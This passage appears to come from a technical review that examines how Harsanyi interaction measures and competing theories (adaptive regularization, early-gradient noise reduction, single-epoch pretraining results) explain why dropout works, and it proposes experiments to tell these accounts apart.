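All three normalizations make the unchanged pair look stronger. A paper using any of them could report that the technique shifts the network toward simple interactions when it only weakened a complex one. Zhang and colleagues argue that normalization is necessary for a fair comparison between networks, and they are right that raw values alone would favor networks with small scores. Reporting both raw and normalized values would let readers tell whether simple interactions grew stronger or complex ones grew weaker.

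Normalization also can't correct for the choice of output. If the log-odds start at 0 and two pieces of evidence each add 2, there is no interaction in the log-odds. But the probability is 50% with neither piece, 88% with either one and 98% with both, so the interaction in probability is −28 percentage points. This matters for the ResNets that Zhang and colleagues scored on probabilities. They checked the effect of the choice of output by comparing interactions in the class score with interactions in the loss for VGG-11, and found similar behavior. The check is useful, but it covers only one network, which is not a ResNet.

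Different measures of interaction also give different values for the same network. Zhang and colleagues compared three on a network trained on handwritten digits. In units of $10^{-4}$, their own measure gave 5.76, the Hessian (the second derivative of the output with respect to two inputs) gave 5.09, and Integrated Hessians, which average second derivatives between the baseline and the input, gave 0.81. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the measures differ even for the function $ab$. At $a = b = 1$ with a baseline of 0, the first two give 1 and the third gives 0.25. The comparison covered only one network, so it doesn't show whether dropout lowers all three measures, which would be more informative.

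### Sampling error and the limit of about a dozen variables

Zhang and colleagues divided each image into a 16-by-16 grid, which gives 32,640 pairs of patches. They measured 80 of these pairs per image, using 500 samples for each pair, and took the close agreement between repeated estimates as evidence of accuracy.

This check can miss a bias. Suppose a pair has no interaction on average, but its joint effect varies between contexts with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The absolute value of an average over 500 contexts will be about $0.036\sigma$ instead of zero. The same upward bias appears in every repetition, so the estimates can agree closely and all be too high. A technique that made joint effects less variable would then appear to weaken interactions. Multiplying two independent estimates for each pair, instead of taking the absolute value of one, would remove the bias, because the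 product averages zero when the true interaction is zero.

Harsanyi interactions have no sampling error when researchers run the model on every masked version of the input, but this takes so much computation that they can use only about a dozen variables. Cheng and colleagues, for example, use ten randomly chosen patches per image.

Everything outside the chosen set becomes background, which can make an interaction among many variables look like one among fewer. If $c$ is a background variable that stays visible in the running example, the network appears to compute $2a + 7ab$, and the three-way interaction has become part of the pair. Suppose that an image has 100 patches, ten of which are variables while the rest stay visible. A three-patch interaction has at least one patch among the ten 27% of the time. In those cases, it looks like a single-patch effect 91% of the time, like a pair 9%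 of the time, and like a three-patch interaction less than one time in 300.

Applying the same selection to both networks keeps comparisons of total strength fair, but a claim about "complex" interactions also needs their sizes to be right. For short texts, researchers can avoid selection. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) used all 15 tokens of selected film-review sentences, which takes 32,768 maskings, and tested whether a few salient interactions could match BERT's outputs. Using the whole input isn't feasible for full images or long prompts.

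Choosing the mixture of AND and OR interactions with the smallest total strength adds to the apparent sparsity. With ten variables there are 2,046 possible interactions but only 1,023 outputs to match (not counting the fully masked one), so an ideal optimizer can always set at least half of the interactions to zero, even if the outputs are random numbers. Real networks usually have far fewer salient interactions than that, so this selection can't explain all of the sparsity. Running the same optimizer on shuffled outputs would show how much of the sparsity it explains.

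### Independent replication and criticism

Independent replications of the Shanghai group's measurements are hard to find. The distillation study comes from Tongji University, but one of its researchers, Wen Shen, has published with Quanshi Zhang, and it uses the group's definitions. Lengerich and colleagues come closest to an independent confirmation. They used a different definition and also found that dropout suppresses interactions. Their work supports the first link for dropout but does not cover distillation, fine-tuning or pre-training.

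Published criticism specifically of Harsanyi-based explanations also seems scarce, though there is a broader debate about explaining networks after training. Ren and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's warning that inaccurate explanations could do harm in high-stakes uses, and respond with mathematical guarantees such as the matching property.

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* compared its explanations with those of six other methods, including Shapley values and occlusion, and reported that its own were much more faithful. But its faithfulness score measures whether the effects in an explanation add up to the network's output under the paper's own causal model. This favors Harsanyi interactions, which do so by definition, over Shapley values, which were not designed to. A more neutral comparison would test which explanation best predicts the network's output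 after input changes that none of the methods used, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

### Dropout as adaptive weight regularization

In 2013, Stefan Wager, Sida Wang and Percy Liang proposed that dropout acts as an adaptive form of weight regularization. A model that simply adds up its inputs shows the idea. If the score is $\sum_j w_j x_j$ and rescaled dropout at rate $p$ masks the inputs, the variance of the score is

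$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2.$$

Under squared error, this variance is added to the average loss. In logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability $q$, the added loss is approximately

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2.$$

Ordinary weight decay penalizes a weight equally on every example. Dropout's penalty applies only when the weight's input is present, so the weight for a word that occurs in 1% of documents is penalized only on those documents. The penalty also nearly disappears when the model is confident, because it scales with $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability. This factor falls from 0.25 when $q$ is 50% to about 0.01 when $q$ is 99%.

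This account overlaps with the interaction account. For a product of $k$ variables, the corresponding variance factor is $(1-p)^{-k} - 1$, which equals $p/(1-p)$ when $k = 1$. Dropout therefore penalizes single-variable effects too, but it penalizes larger products more. The two accounts differ on which part of the penalty is useful.

Logistic regression can help distinguish the two explanations because its log-odds contain no interactions between inputs. Dropout should not improve such a model if it works only by suppressing interactions, but it should still help if adaptive regularization is enough, especially with many inputs and few examples. Wager, Wang and Liang developed their 2013 theory of adaptive regularization for models of this kind, so dropout can regularize a model that has no interactions to suppress. It is still unknown how much of dropout's benefit in deep networks comes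 from adaptive regularization. Zhang and colleagues mention the 2013 theory but report no experiment that would distinguish it from their own. They could have trained a logistic regression and a deep network on the same features and compared how much dropout improved each.

The weight decay experiments by Lengerich and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they used the ordinary penalty. A deep network trained with an adaptive weight penalty and no dropout would be a better comparison.

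### Dropout as a way to steady early gradients

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, propose that dropout can also help a network fit its training data. A network normally calculates each update from a small batch of examples, so the gradient differs from the one for the whole dataset. They measure the difference in direction as

$$\text{error} = \text{average of } \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(g_{\text{batch}}, g_{\text{full}})\big),$$

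which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 0.5 when they are at right angles. In a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, dropout at 0.1 lowered this error for about the first 1,000 updates and raised it afterwards. Across several networks and optimizers, the average early error fell by 7% to 19%.

This suggested using dropout early and then switching it off. The results for three small networks, averaged over three runs, were:

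| Network | Accuracy: none | Standard | Early | Training loss: none | Standard | Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9 | 67.9 | 74.3 | 3.443 | 3.885 | 3.394 |
| Mixer-S | 71.0 | 67.1 | 71.3 | 3.635 | 4.058 | 3.591 |
| Swin-F | 74.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 | 3.411 | 3.717 | 3.378 |

The gains in accuracy were small, but the typical standard deviation was only 0.14 points, and the training loss fell each time. The theory that dropout works by reducing over-fitting doesn't predict a better fit to the training data. A defender of the interaction account could still argue that suppressing large interactions early lets the network learn simple ones first, which makes the rest easier to learn.

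Batch size distinguishes the two accounts better. On the gradient account, dropout should help less as batches grow, because a larger batch gives a gradient closer to that of the whole dataset. The chance that a set of $k$ units survives dropout, $(1-p)^k$, doesn't depend on batch size. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that early dropout helped with batches of up to 4,096 images but brought no meaningful gain at 8,192. This supports the gradient account of early dropout, though they tested only one architecture.

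The experiments with early dropout did not measure interactions. Doing so would provide a second test. If networks trained with early dropout classify new images better than networks trained without it, but their large interactions are as strong or stronger at the end of training, weaker interactions can't explain the gain.

Another of their results fits the interaction account better. In larger networks that over-fitted, they switched on stochastic depth, a form of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers, only after the first 50 passes through the data. Compared with using it throughout, this raised accuracy from 81.6% to 82.3% in one network and from 78.0% to 78.6% in another. If networks learn large, over-fitted interactions mostly late in training, as the two-phase studies report, suppressing them late should be enough. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of training.

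### Dropout in language-model pre-training

Dropout has become less common in language models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a rate of 0.1, and the LLaMA paper reports none. Many language models train on so much text that they process each passage only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorize it.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether dropout still helps when a language model makes only one pass over its training data. They trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using different amounts of dropout. Models trained without dropout had a lower loss on new text. The Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when trained without it. BERT trained without dropout answered questions better after fine-tuning and was slightly better at judging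 whether one sentence follows from another. In the largest model, the harm grew with the dropout rate.

The interaction account is compatible with this result. If a model never sees the same text twice, it has less chance to learn accidental large interactions, and dropout mainly delays learning the real ones. But any theory that treats dropout as a regularizer predicts the same result, so it doesn't favor interactions over adaptive weight regularization as an explanation.

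This is harder to explain with the gradient account. Early dropout, which Liu, Bauer and Manning applied for the first 35% of training, also did worse than no dropout. Their batches were small, with 32 sequences for the smaller Pythia model and only four for the larger, so the gradients should have been noisy and early dropout should have had plenty of noise to correct. The dropout rate may have been wrong, since Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the benefit in vision transformers depended strongly on it. *STLM Engineering Report* (2024) tested dropout after the embedding and attention layers of a language model and found that its position made little difference.

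Liu, Bauer and Manning also tried to change facts stored in BERT. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well with or without it. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. If so, dropout might strengthen some interactions between hidden units, because redundant units interact negatively. Zhang and colleagues found weaker interactions overall with dropout, but they averaged absolute values, so they could have missed an increase in redundancy. Reporting positive and negative interactions separately would reveal any such increase.

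The language models are easy to test because Liu, Bauer and Manning released them along with their code. Their grammar benchmark covers 67 kinds of sentence pair, and many of its sentences are short enough to mask every word. Researchers could find the pairs where the model without dropout relies most on large interactions, and check whether dropout lowers accuracy most on those. If accuracy drops just as much on pairs that need only single words or two-word combinations, dropout is probably slowing learning in general.
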